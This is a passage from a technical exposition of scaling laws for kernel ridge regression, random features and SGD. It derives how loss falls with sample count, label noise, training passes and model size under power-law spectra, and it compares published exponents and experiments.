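For λ_i = i^(-α), let k be the index at which λ_k = κ, so that k = κ^(-1/α). Then L_i = 1/(1 + (i/k)^α), and replacing the sum over directions with an integral gives

Σ_i L_i ≈ k c, with c = (π/α)/sin(π/α).

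Setting this equal to n for a ridgeless fit puts the boundary at k = n/c, and therefore

κ = (c/n)^α ∝ n^(-α).

In the running example, α = 1.5 and c ≈ 2.42. With 1,000 samples and no ridge penalty, κ is about 0.00012. Learnability is 0.89 at direction 100, 0.5 near direction 413 and 0.21 at direction 1,000. Learnability summed over all directions equals the number of samples, 1,000, and about half of that total comes from directions beyond the thousandth, each of which contributes only a little.

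The constant c measures how much the tail absorbs. With the same 1,000 samples, the boundary is near direction 827 at α = 3 and near direction 99 at α = 1.1. For α ≤ 1, an infinite list of directions would absorb any number of samples, so κ is defined only for a finite list, and its value depends on where the list ends.

A ridge penalty moves the boundary to an earlier direction. In the example, a penalty of δ = 0.12 raises κ to about 2.3 times its ridgeless value, uses up 430 of the 1,000 units, and moves the boundary to about direction 236.

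Each additional sample raises L_i by an amount proportional to L_i(1 − L_i), so the gain is largest for half-learned directions. At n = 1,000, direction 413 gains about 2,100 times as much as direction 1, which is already almost fully learned.

*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) had already shown this ordering, known as spectral bias. It calculates the test error along each direction and shows that an extra sample reduces the error by a larger percentage where the eigenvalue is larger. Its clearest example uses inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The eigenfunctions are polynomials, and for large d about d^k/k! of them have degree k and share one eigenvalue, so the model learns them in stages. When n grows in proportion to d², the model has learned the polynomials of degree 1, is learning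 those of degree 2 and has captured almost nothing of higher degrees. A power-law spectrum has no such groups, so the boundary between learned and unlearned directions moves smoothly as n grows.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan confirmed the stages in kernel regression, and their formulas predicted the total error of networks with 500 to 10,000 units per layer. On 8,000 MNIST images, kernel regression again reduced error fastest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

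Higher learnability does not always mean a lower error. If the target lies wholly along direction i, Simon, Dickens and colleagues find that the first few samples *increase* the test loss whenever

λ_i < Σ_j λ_j² / (2(Σ_j λ_j + δ)).

In the running example without a ridge penalty, this applies to every direction from the third onward. With so few samples, the fit assigns most of the signal to stronger directions, and the resulting errors outweigh the small part it captures correctly.

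### Other meanings of "learnable"

L_i describes a single direction and depends on the features, the sample size and the ridge penalty, but not on the target. Papers also call a whole target easy or hard to learn. This depends on how the target's signal is distributed across the directions, which the exponents β and r summarize. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) calls this property task-model alignment and measures it by the share of signal power in the first k directions. If one target has a larger share than another for every k, its loss relative to its total signal is lower at every sample size.

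Averaging L_i over directions, weighted by each direction's share of the signal, gives one number for a whole target. With 1,000 samples in the running example, this average is 99.7 percent. If β were 1.2 instead of 2, every L_i would stay the same but the average would drop to about 72 percent.

A target can also be called "learnable" if some weighted sum of the features reproduces it. Every direction with positive variance is learnable in this sense, even if its L_i is small at the current sample size. Any part of the target that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce has learnability zero at every n, and it enters the test loss formulas exactly as label noise does.

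### Samples compared with training time

After t steps on the population loss, gradient descent has captured a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t of each coefficient, or approximately

1 − exp(−ηλ_i t).

If we set κ = 1/(ηt), this fraction and L_i both depend only on the ratio λ_i/κ, and both increase with it. More samples and more training therefore bring in the directions in the same order. (The boundary in the time law used 2ηt because it tracked the squared error, which shrinks twice as fast.)

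The table compares the two in the running example. With η = 0.5, about 16,800 steps on the population loss give the same κ as a ridgeless fit to 1,000 samples.

| Direction | Captured by the fit to 1,000 samples | Captured after 16,800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 413 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Far beyond the boundary, both fractions are close to λ_i/κ. But in the leading directions, ridge regression leaves a fraction of about κ/λ_i uncaptured, while gradient descent leaves only exp(−λ_i/κ). The slower decay of ridge regression's uncaptured fraction limits how quickly its loss can fall when the target is concentrated in those directions.

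The same two formulas apply when both methods use one fixed dataset, with that dataset's eigenvalues replacing the population ones. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared gradient descent in very small steps with ridge regression in this setting. They matched the training time ηt to n/δ and proved that the average squared error of the weights under gradient descent is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every moment of training. The bound holds for any features. It also applies to the error on new data, but only on average over targets whose weights have equal variance in every direction, which is the β = α case.

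The boundary moves in proportion to n for a ridgeless fit and in proportion to t^(1/α) for training. In the running example, doubling the number of samples doubles the boundary's position, but doubling it through training takes 2.8 times as many steps. A single pass over the data therefore captures fewer directions than a full fit to the same samples. Taking the 1,000 samples one at a time with η = 0.5 gives ηt = 500, which moves the boundary for the average weights only to about direction 63, compared with 413 for the full fit.

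In practice both the samples and the training time are limited. Simon, Dickens and colleagues treat this case by using ridge regression as a stand-in for training stopped at time τ = n/δ. With κ₀ as the ridgeless value of κ, a power-law spectrum gives

1 = (κ₀/κ)^(1/α) + 1/(τκ).

When τ is far below 1/κ₀, κ is about 1/τ, and extra samples hardly change what the model captures. When τ is far above 1/κ₀, κ is about κ₀, and extra training hardly matters. The crossover time is proportional to n^α. In the running example, it corresponds to the same 16,800 steps for 1,000 samples and would be 32 times longer for 10,000.

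This accounts for what Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) called the deep bootstrap: a network's error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of its training set until the network has nearly fitted that set. Simon, Dickens and colleagues reproduced the effect with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern in kernel ridge regression on MNIST. In the kernel model, the error curves for different n overlapped at first and separated close to τ = 1/κ₀. They did not calculate κ₀ for the convolutional network, so the agreement there is only in the shape of the curves.

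### The Gaussian approximation behind the formulas

The conservation law is exact, but the common κ depends on Gaussian universality, an assumption that treats the components φ_i as independent normal variables. Real components can be far from independent. On a circle, they are sines and cosines of a single angle, so the angle determines all of them. Simon, Dickens and colleagues note that their derivation does not need full normality and mainly requires that each κ_i vary little from sample to sample. They also say that nobody has yet satisfactorily explained why the assumption works so well on realistic data.

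In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) prove that the resulting formula for the test loss holds for a broad class of kernels, and they give explicit error bounds at finite n. Their conditions limit extreme values of the leading components and require the remaining ones to act together almost like an added ridge penalty. They also compared the formula with ridgeless regression on MNIST images of two digits, using three kernels and up to 20,000 samples, and the two agreed closely.

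The Gaussian approximation can fail when the data have few dimensions and the ridge penalty is very small. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) studies a one-dimensional input x whose label is its sign, with data that become sparse near zero. When the density there is proportional to |x|, the Gaussian formula predicts that the loss of a ridgeless fit falls as n^(-4/3), but it actually falls as 1/n. Nearly all the error lies between the two training points closest to zero, one on each side, so it depends on where those two points fall and never averages out. With a ridge penalty well above n^(-1/2), the prediction is correct in this example. Without one, the predicted exponent becomes correct only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

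Label noise also makes the details of the data matter less. Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024), in *Generalization Error of Spectral Algorithms*, compare two very different models, Gaussian features and evenly spaced points on a circle. Given the same power-law spectrum and target, the two have the same loss at large n if the labels are noisy, but different losses if they are not. They expect the agreement under noise to extend to many other models but prove it only for these two.

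All of these formulas concern squared error, and the approximation is less reliable for other losses. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines random feature models in which n and p both grow as the square of the input dimension. If the target depends on only a few directions of the input, the Gaussian prediction fails when either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic. Adding a few non-Gaussian components to the Gaussian model corrects the prediction. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is not quadratic, so the formulas' success in regression may not carry over to them.

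## How loss falls with the number of training samples

The total signal in directions beyond k falls as k^(-(β-1)), so the exponent of the loss in n depends on how quickly the boundary between learned and unlearned directions moves as the training set grows. This rate differs between training methods, and label noise changes how far the boundary should move. The same α and β can therefore produce several different scaling laws.

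### Exact fits to noiseless labels

Kernel ridge regression makes two kinds of error along each direction. The missed part of the coefficient adds (1 − L_i)² s_i to the loss, and random variation between training sets adds L_i² times the loss, divided by n. Adding up both errors over all directions, together with the label noise, gives an equation with the loss on both sides. Its solution is

loss = [σ² + Σ_i (1 − L_i)² s_i] / [1 − (1/n) Σ_i L_i²].

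For a power-law spectrum and no ridge penalty, Σ_i L_i² is about (1 − 1/α)n. The denominator is then 1/α, so the random errors multiply the loss by α at every sample size and leave the exponent unchanged.

Suppose σ² = 0. Far beyond the boundary L_i is close to zero, so the model misses nearly all of s_i. The boundary moves in proportion to n, so this missed signal falls as n^(-(β-1)), just like the signal beyond direction n. Far before the boundary, the model misses about (κ/λ_i)² s_i, which is proportional to κ² i^(2α−β). If β is below 2α + 1, the sum of these terms comes mostly from directions near the boundary and also falls as n^(-(β-1)). If β is above 2α + 1, the first few directions dominate the sum, and it falls as κ², or n^(-2α). Together,

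loss ∝ n^(-min(β−1, 2α)).

In the running example the exponent is 1, and replacing the sums with integrals gives a loss of about 2.9/n. With 1,000 samples the loss is about 0.0029, or 0.2 percent of its starting value. This loss is about three times the signal beyond direction 1,000, because the fit learns many earlier directions only partly and adds random errors.

The 2α term limits how fast the loss can fall, an effect known as saturation. It applies when r exceeds 1, meaning nearly all the signal lies in the leading directions. For α = 1.5 and β = 5, the signal beyond direction n falls as n^(-4), but the loss falls only as n^(-3) because the small error left in the strongest directions is larger than everything the model misses in the tail. Removing the ridge penalty doesn't remove this limit, because the unlearned directions keep κ above zero, which has the same effect as a penalty.

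### What label noise changes

When the labels are noisy and the model fits them exactly, the formula above gives a loss that levels off at ασ², which is (α − 1)σ² above the lowest possible loss. This excess is half of σ² in the running example, 10 percent of σ² at α = 1.1 and twice σ² at α = 3. More samples don't reduce it, because each one adds another noisy label for the model to fit. The excess is smaller for flat spectra because the fit spreads the noise over many low-variance directions.

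A ridge penalty limits how much noise the model fits. Cui and colleagues let the penalty per sample, δ/n, shrink as n^(-ℓ) and found four regimes. If ℓ is at least α, the penalty is too weak to change κ from its ridgeless value. If ℓ is below α, the penalty sets κ ≈ n^(-ℓ), which puts the boundary at about k = n^(ℓ/α). The missed signal is then proportional to k^(-(β-1)). The noise adds about σ²k/n, because the model fits roughly k coefficients and each adds about σ²/n. The table shows how the loss in excess of σ² falls when β is below 2α + 1.

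| Penalty per sample, n^(-ℓ) | Missed signal dominates | Noise dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (ℓ ≥ α) | n^(-(β-1)) | no decrease |
| Strong (ℓ < α) | n^(-ℓ(β-1)/α) | n^(-(1−ℓ/α)) |

For a given ℓ, a learning curve can move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one as n grows. With ℓ = 1 in the running example, the excess loss falls first as n^(-2/3) and later as n^(-1/3). If ℓ is at most α/β, the penalty is always strong enough to keep the noise from dominating.

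The best penalty balances the two contributions. Setting k^(-(β-1)) equal to σ²k/n puts the boundary near (n/σ²)^(1/β), and the excess loss then falls as

n^(-(β−1)/β).

This corresponds to ℓ = α/β. In the running example, noise lowers the exponent from 1 to 1/2, so halving the excess loss takes four times as many samples instead of twice as many. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 samples, the best boundary is near direction 32 and the excess loss is about 0.05. An exact fit puts the boundary near direction 413 and gives an excess loss of about 0.5.

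The boundary can't move beyond the ridgeless one, so when samples are few and noise is low, the best penalty is close to zero and the loss still falls at the noiseless rate. This lasts until n is about σ^(-2/(β−1)). The loss falls at the slower rate from that point if β ≤ 2, and from about n = 1/σ² if β is larger. For σ = 0.01, the slower rate starts at around 10,000 samples in the running example, but at around 10²⁰ if β is 1.2. A learning curve that follows the noiseless law therefore doesn't show that the labels are noise-free.

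### A conflict between published exponents

Before this work, the literature contained two formulas for the exponent in what looked like the same problem. Statistical theory going back to Caponnetto and De Vito gave 2αr/(1 + 2αr), which equals (β − 1)/β. In 2020, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, and separately Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, reported a much faster decay, with exponent 2αr, or β − 1, and supported it with experiments. Spigler and colleagues said the results differed because the older theory describes the worst case and theirs describes the typical case.

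Cui and colleagues showed that both exponents are correct for typical Gaussian data. The exponents differ because the older results assumed noisy labels and a tuned penalty, while the newer ones assumed no noise. The derivation by Cui and colleagues lets the number of features go to infinity before n. They do not fully justify this step, but simulations matched the predicted learning curves very closely.

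They also tested the exponents on real data with added label noise. The tasks were telling odd from even digits in MNIST, telling T-shirts from coats in Fashion MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), and predicting the critical temperatures of superconductors. They estimated α and r from the kernel and the labels, without the learning curves, so the curves were an independent check. With no penalty, one Fashion MNIST curve fell at the noiseless rate, then flattened, as predicted. The results with a tuned penalty were less clear. The noisy rate seemed to appear on MNIST, but only the noiseless rate appeared on Fashion MNIST. For superconductors, the two predicted exponents, about 0.25 and 0.20, were too close to tell apart.

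For r above 1, ridge regression hits its ceiling with noisy labels too, and its exponent stays at 2α/(1 + 2α) however easy the target becomes. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) shows that gradient descent on the same samples still achieves 2αr/(1 + 2αr) if it is stopped at the right time. For α = 1.5 and β = 5, the exponents are 0.75 for ridge regression and 0.8 for gradient descent. Gradient descent avoids the ceiling because it leaves much less error in the leading directions than ridge regression does.

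### When an exact fit is best

Classical statistics advises against fitting noisy labels exactly. Simon and colleagues find that under power laws an exact fit can still be the best choice, even with some noise. They measure the noise relative to the loss that an exact fit would have if the labels were noiseless. As n grows, the best ridge penalty leaves a training error that is negligible next to the test error if and only if

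relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

This condition follows from the loss formula. Suppose adding a small penalty to an exact fit moves the boundary back by 1 percent. The missed signal rises by about β − 1 percent, while the multiplier for random errors falls by about α − 1 percent. Without noise, the penalty raises the loss whenever β is greater than α. Noise adds a constant to the missed signal, so the same shift raises their sum by a smaller percentage, which makes the penalty more worthwhile.

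The limit in the running example is 2/3. The noiseless loss is 2.9/n, so an exact fit is best when σ² is below about 1.9/n. A fixed σ² exceeds this threshold once n is large enough, which is why Simon and colleagues let the noise shrink along with the missed signal in their analysis. With 1,000 samples and no noise, the earlier penalty of δ = 0.12 gives a loss 44 percent higher than an exact fit does.

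If β is below α, a nonzero penalty is best even without noise. The training error at the best penalty is then ((α − β)/((α − 1)β))² times the test error. At α = 1.5, the training error is 2 percent of the test error for β = 1.4 and 25 percent for β = 1.2. More generally, Simon and colleagues prove that for every power-law task they consider, the training error at the best penalty stays below the test error by a constant factor as n grows.

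They tested these predictions with convolutional neural tangent kernels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the original labels, test error was lowest on all three datasets when the model fit the training data almost exactly. When they added label noise, test error was lowest at a nonzero training error, as predicted. Using the two exponents and the noise level, they also correctly predicted how test error varied with the amount of fitting, up to an overall constant. However, they estimated β from how fast test error fell with n, so the experiment tests the predicted effect of the penalty but not the law n^(-(β-1)).

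Simon and colleagues use their error formula to prove that, for any eigenvalues and target, more samples never increase the average loss when the penalty is chosen to minimize that loss.

### One pass through the data

SGD often uses each sample only once. With a fixed batch size, the number of steps is then proportional to n. Without label noise, the loss in the signal-dominated phase (α > 1 and β < 2α) therefore falls as n^(-(β−1)/α). In the running example, the exponent is 2/3 instead of 1. Training on 1,000 samples in batches of ten with a learning rate of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.045, roughly 15 times that of an exact fit.

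With label noise, the loss levels off unless the learning rate shrinks during training. Lin and colleagues study a schedule that repeatedly halves it, starting from an initial rate γ. For a model of unlimited size, the boundary after one pass is near k = (γn)^(1/α), apart from logarithmic factors. As in ridge regression, the missed signal is about k^(-(β-1)) and the noise contributes about σ²k/n, so the best boundary is again near n^(1/β).

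A single pass can move the boundary no further than about n^(1/α). If β lies between α and α + 1, the best boundary is within this limit, and reducing γ as n grows reaches it. The exponent is then (β − 1)/β, the same as for ridge regression with the best penalty. In the running example, shrinking γ as n^(-1/4) gives an exponent of 1/2, whereas keeping γ fixed gives only 1/3. If β is below α, the best boundary is beyond the limit. The exponent then stays at (β − 1)/α, and label noise affects only lower-order terms.

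### Several passes

When one pass over the data doesn't reach the best boundary, more passes can. The boundary reaches n^(1/β) after about n^(α/β) steps, or n^(α/β − 1) passes with one sample per step. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) proves that, up to this point, the loss falls with the number of steps at the same rate as if every sample were new. By then, the exponent in n has improved from (β − 1)/α to (β − 1)/β. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach had already shown in 2018 that one pass is not enough for some hard problems. The newer paper adds the effect of a limited model size.

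The running example has β above α, so several passes over the data do not improve its exponent when the labels are noisy. They do help on a harder task with α = 2 and β = 1.5. The useful number of passes there grows as n^(1/3), which is about 10 for 1,000 samples and 100 for a million, ignoring constant factors. These extra passes raise the predicted exponent from 0.25 to 0.33. Lin, Wu and Bartlett simulated this case and found exponents close to both values.

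Without label noise, there is no reason to stop at n^(1/β). Training can continue until the model fits the samples exactly, which takes about n^α steps, or n^(α−1) passes. The table compares exponents for α > 1 and β between 1 and α + 1. In the last two columns, the first number is for noiseless labels and the second for noisy ones.

| Use of the n samples | No label noise | Label noise | α = 1.5, β = 2 | α = 2, β = 1.5 |
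|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SGD, best learning rate | (β−1)/α | (β−1)/max(α, β) | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Repeated passes with the best stopping time, or ridge regression with the best penalty | β−1 | (β−1)/β | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| Exact fit | β−1 | 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.50, 0 |

We therefore can't infer β from a learning curve's exponent unless we also know how the model was trained and how noisy the labels were. For example, an exponent of 0.5 could come from an exact fit with β = 1.5 or from a tuned fit to noisy labels with β = 2.

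### How often data can be repeated

The results so far describe how the useful number of passes grows with n only up to constant factors. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of repetition more precisely, using the effective reuse rate. This is the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for a single pass to match the loss after K passes, with the best constant learning rate in each case. A rate of K means repeated samples are as good as new ones.

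The first case has noisy labels, finitely many features and a fixed smallest eigenvalue. The rate is close to K while K is much smaller than log n, then levels off at a value proportional to log n. This logarithmic limit depends on a constant learning rate. If the learning rate decays during training, one pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss, so repetition can reduce the loss by at most a constant factor.

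Their power-law model has noiseless labels, and each sample contains only one nonzero feature, much as a position in a text contains one word. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(-(α−h)), and its squared size is i^(-h), where h > 0 and α − h > 1. The eigenvalues are therefore proportional to i^(-α). The target weights have equal variance, so β = α.

When a model makes K passes over n samples, repeated samples are as good as new ones up to about K = n^(h/(α−h)), and the loss falls as (Kn)^(-(α−1)/α). Further passes don't help, because the model can't learn features that don't appear in its training samples. Only about the first n^(1/(α−h)) features are likely to appear in n samples. The signal in the rest remains in the loss, which then depends on n alone, as n^(-(α−1)/(α−h)).

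This model shows that α and β do not always determine the exponent, even with noiseless labels and unlimited training. With α = β = 4.5 and h = 1, the loss eventually falls as 1/n, compared with n^(-3.5) for Gaussian features with the same α and β. A sample with one nonzero feature contains information about only that feature, whereas a Gaussian sample contains some information about every direction. The Gaussian law can therefore greatly overstate how fast the loss falls for data in which most features are usually absent. In simulations with these values, the highest reuse rate grew as n^0.279, close to the predicted n^(2/7).

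Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for comparison, for one pass on 200 billion fresh tokens. Repeated data were nearly as good as new data for the first few passes. With a billion tokens, the reuse rate fell to 75 percent of the number of passes after about five passes. Larger datasets took more passes to reach this point, and the increase was consistent with logarithmic growth in dataset size.

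Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) assumed that the reuse rate depends only on the number of passes, so in their formula it levels off at about 16 for any dataset. The new experiments contradict that assumption, but they cover only a tenfold range of dataset sizes and one small model, so the logarithmic trend may not hold for much larger datasets.

### Early stopping

On a fixed dataset with noisy labels, gradient descent first learns the strong directions and later fits more and more noise, so the test loss falls and then rises. After t steps at learning rate η, gradient descent has learned roughly the first (ηt)^(1/α) directions, and the best stopping time satisfies ηt ∝ n^(α/β). Lin, Wu and Bartlett prove that stopping then gives the exponent (β − 1)/β when β is below α + 1. In the running example, the best training time grows as n^0.75, while the time needed for an almost exact fit grows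 as n^1.5.

Early stopping thus has the same effect on the exponent as a tuned ridge penalty. Results for classification losses are less complete. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) notes that work on logistic regression more often describes the limit of infinite training time than the effect of early stopping.

*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) follows the test loss throughout training on a finite dataset. The labels are noiseless, but training continuously adds random noise of fixed strength T to the weights, as a simple model of SGD noise. The target weights have equal variance, so β = α.

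In this theory, a finite dataset links the directions. The average error along each direction depends on its earlier values through a memory function that is the same for all directions and is determined by the whole spectrum. Directions with larger eigenvalues are still learned first, but the slow directions delay learning in all the others. Simulations with 100 samples and 100 features agreed with these predictions.

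To derive scaling laws, Kramp and colleagues ignore this slowdown. The missed signal then falls as (nt)^(-(1−1/α)), while the accumulated noise grows as T t^(1/α) n^(-(1−1/α)). Both depend on n in the same way, so the best stopping time does not depend on the number of samples:

t* = (1 − 1/α)/(2T).

The loss at that time is proportional to (n/T)^(-(1−1/α)), apart from a correction for the finite number of features. For α = 1.5, t* = 1/(6T) and the exponent is −1/3. Simulations confirmed that t* is proportional to 1/T, but the small number of features noticeably affected the lowest loss.

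Kramp and colleagues' stopping time does not depend on n, but it agrees with the rule for label noise once the units are matched. They sum the gradient over all samples instead of averaging it, so the model learns n times as fast. With averaged gradients, their best training time would grow in proportion to n, which matches n^(α/β) when β = α. The exponent 1 − 1/α also equals (β − 1)/β in that case.

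They also varied the strength of weight decay, a ridge penalty applied throughout training. Stronger weight decay limited the late rise in test loss but barely changed the lowest loss or when it occurred.

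## How loss falls with model size and compute

The laws for training time and sample size apply to a model that can use every direction in feature space. A network of finite size can't, but the simplest way to add a size limit doesn't make the loss fall as the model grows. Suppose a linear regression has p features and the target is a weighted sum of those same features. Maloney and colleagues point out that every feature added to the model also enters the target, so a larger model has a harder target to learn. If the number of samples n exceeds p and the labels are noiseless, the fit recovers all the weights and the loss is zero at every such p. With noisy labels, the loss exceeds the noise variance σ² by about σ²p/(n − p), which rises with p. For 1,000 samples, going from 100 features to 500 raises this excess from 0.11σ² to σ².

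Maloney and colleagues therefore define the task separately from the model. The target depends on a fixed, very large set of hidden features, and the model receives only p random linear combinations of them. Raising p gives the model more information about these features without changing the task.

This random mixing discards information that real data seem to keep. In one test, Maloney and colleagues projected their hidden features down to 784 inputs and computed 20,000 random nonlinear features from them. The loss stopped falling once there were more than 784 samples. The loss kept falling when they used MNIST images of sevens and nines, which have 784 pixels each.

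### What p random features can represent

With unlimited data, training finds the best approximation to the target that the p random features allow. In unit-variance coordinates, this approximation is the orthogonal projection of the target onto a random p-dimensional subspace. The diagonal entries of the projection matrix are the fractions captured along each direction, and they sum to p. Their averages have the familiar form L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), where κ now solves

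p = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

This is the equation for a ridgeless fit with p in place of n. The loss is

loss = σ² + Σ_i (1 − L_i) s_i.

Defilippis and colleagues obtain both formulas as the limit of their theorem when n goes to infinity.

The factor 1 − L_i appears here without the square it had in the formula for samples. The model misses a fraction 1 − L_i of the coefficient on direction i, which adds (1 − L_i)² s_i to the loss. Random features can't produce direction i on its own, so the best fit also puts unwanted coefficients on other directions, which adds L_i(1 − L_i) s_i. The two terms sum to (1 − L_i) s_i. For a strong direction, the unwanted coefficients add far more to the loss than the missed part does.

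Under the power laws, κ ∝ p^(-α) and the boundary between learned and unlearned directions lies near p/c, with the same constant c as before. Well before the boundary, each direction contributes about κ s_i/λ_i, which is proportional to κ i^(α−β). If β is below α + 1, most of the sum comes from directions around the boundary and it falls as p^(-(β-1)). If β is above α + 1, the first few directions dominate and it falls as κ. Together,

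loss − σ² ∝ p^(-min(β−1, α)).

In the running example (α = 1.5, β = 2), the exponent is 1, the same as the exponent for sample size. Replacing the sum with an integral gives a loss of about 5.8/p, compared with 2.9/n for an exact fit to n noiseless samples. More generally, for β below α + 1, a model limited to p features has 1/(α + 1 − β) times the loss of an unlimited model fitted to p samples. This ratio is 1 when β = α and grows without limit as β approaches α + 1.

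The exponents also differ beyond that point. With α = 1.5 and β = 3, the size exponent stops at 1.5, while the sample exponent reaches 2. A model with 1,000 random features and unlimited data has a loss of about 0.0003, compared with about 0.000007 for a model of unlimited size fitted to 1,000 noiseless samples.

The random mixing causes this ceiling. A model that could select the p strongest directions would miss only the signal beyond direction p, so its exponent would be β − 1 for every β. In the running example, its loss would be 1/p, about a sixth of the loss with random features.

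### When samples and features are both limited

For finite n and p, Maloney and colleagues solve the case β = α. Let m be the smaller of n and p, and let m′ be the larger. Without a ridge penalty or label noise,

loss ≈ c^α m^(-(α-1)) / (1 − m/m′).

Swapping n and p leaves the loss unchanged because the training-set features are the product of two interchangeable Gaussian matrices, one holding the data and the other the random combinations. Label noise breaks this symmetry, and so does a target with β different from α, as seen in the factor 1/(α + 1 − β).

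The formula diverges at n = p, where the ridgeless model badly overfits the randomness of its own features. The best ridge penalty removes the peak. In simulations the loss then closely followed

loss ≈ c^α (1/n + 1/p)^(α−1).

This is a special case of a formula that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted to language models, with equal exponents for data and size. At α = 1.5, a model with ten times as many features as samples has a loss only 5 percent above that of an infinitely large model, so enlarging it further would barely reduce the loss. Increasing n and p in proportion makes the best use of both.

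If the hidden list has only M features, subtracting M^(-(α-1)) inside the formula improves the fit. The formula then becomes c^α [(1/n + 1/p)^(α−1) − M^(-(α-1))]. Maloney and colleagues suggest fitting this version to language models to estimate M for natural language.

Atanasov and colleagues credit Bahri and colleagues (2021) with naming the two ways the loss depends on n and p. Resolution-limited scaling is the dependence on the scarcer resource, with exponents set by α and β. Variance-limited scaling is the dependence on the more plentiful one. As that resource grows, the loss approaches a plateau, and the gap above it shrinks with exponent 1, whatever the spectrum. Both kinds of scaling occur together in the ridgeless formula. For p far above n, the loss is approximately c^α n^(-(α-1)) (1 + n/p), so the plateau depends on n and the gap above it falls as 1/p. Defilippis and colleagues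 use the names differently, calling the limit of unlimited data variance-limited and the limit of unlimited model size resolution-limited.

### How large the model has to be

Defilippis and colleagues let β differ from α and add label noise and a ridge penalty per sample of n^(-ℓ). Their theorem is easiest to read in terms of the boundary k, which is the smallest of three numbers: n, p and n^(ℓ/α). Up to constant factors, the loss in excess of σ² is

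k^(-min(β−1, 2α)) + (k/p) k^(-min(β−1, α)) + σ²k/n.

The outer terms are the missed signal and the fitted noise from the sample laws. The middle term comes from the random mixing of features. For β below α + 1, this term is never larger than the missed signal, so model size matters only when p is the smallest of the three numbers.

For easier targets, model size can limit the loss even when p is much larger than n. With α = 1.5, β = 3, noiseless labels and an exact fit, the missed signal falls as n^(-2), but the middle term is n^(-0.5)/p. If p grows in proportion to n, the loss falls only as n^(-1.5). For the loss to fall as n^(-2), p must be about n^1.5, or roughly 32,000 features for 1,000 samples. Atanasov and colleagues call this variance-dominated scaling, because the extra loss comes from variation between random draws of the features.

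With noisy labels and the best ridge penalty, the boundary lies near n^(1/β) and the loss falls as n^(-(β−1)/β). The smallest model that achieves this rate, for β up to 2α + 1, has about

p = n^(max(1, β−α)/β)

features. For α = 1.5 and a million samples, this is 1,000 features at β = 2, about 250 at β = 2.5 and 1,000 again at β = 3, ignoring constant factors. Up to β = 2.5, a more concentrated target requires fewer directions. Above 2.5, the model needs extra features to suppress the errors from mixing.

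Rudi and Rosasco showed in 2017 that n^((α−1+2r)/(1+2αr)) features are enough for targets with r ≥ 1/2. At β = 3 this is about 4,600 features for a million samples, so their bound was too high by a factor that grows with n.

For β below α + 1, a small model can also take the place of the ridge penalty. A model with n^(1/β) features can't fit much noise, so it reaches the best rate even with a weaker penalty than usual.

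The proof covers the best choice of penalty but not every combination of n, p and ℓ. To check their formula on real data, Defilippis and colleagues trained on 300 Fashion MNIST images with varying numbers of random features. The measured errors closely matched the formula at several ridge penalties.

### One pass of SGD

Large language models usually see most of their data once or a few times, so a theory of full fits describes them poorly. Lin and colleagues analyze a single pass of SGD over n samples and prove that

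loss = σ² + Θ(p^(-(α-1))) + Θ(n^(-(α-1)/α)),

where Θ means "up to constant factors" and the last term leaves out a logarithmic correction. In their notation, with M parameters and N samples, the two terms are M^(-(a−1)) and N^(-(a−1)/a). The formula has the same form as the one fitted to language models.

The theorem assumes Gaussian features, eigenvalues that follow i^(-α) exactly with α > 1, labels equal to a linear function of the features plus noise, and target weights of equal variance, which makes β = α. The learning rate follows the halving schedule described earlier and must start below a fixed constant.

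Classical statistics predicts another term, the variance from fitting label noise, which grows with model size. Fits to language models show no sign of it. In the linear model this term is about

min(p, (γn)^(1/α))/n,

where γ is the initial learning rate. A single pass learns only about (γn)^(1/α) directions, so a model with more parameters than that does not fit more noise. If p is smaller, the variance is about p/n, which is below the p^(-(α-1)) already in the law. If p is larger, the variance is about γ times the term in n. It therefore never changes the form of the law.

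Lin and colleagues simulated this model and fitted the exponents using the method Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models. For α = 1.5, they found exponents of 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. For α = 2, they found 1.07 and 0.49, against predictions of 1 and 0.5. They suggest that real scaling laws also look simple because large language models underfit their data. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that the simple formula no longer fits after several passes over the data, when a model has more opportunity to fit noise.

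The best model size for a given dataset also depends on how the model is trained. With full fits and β = α, the best p grows in proportion to n. With one pass, the two terms balance at p ∝ n^(1/α). At α = 1.5, the number of parameters then grows only about 22-fold when the amount of data grows 100-fold.

### Dividing a computing budget

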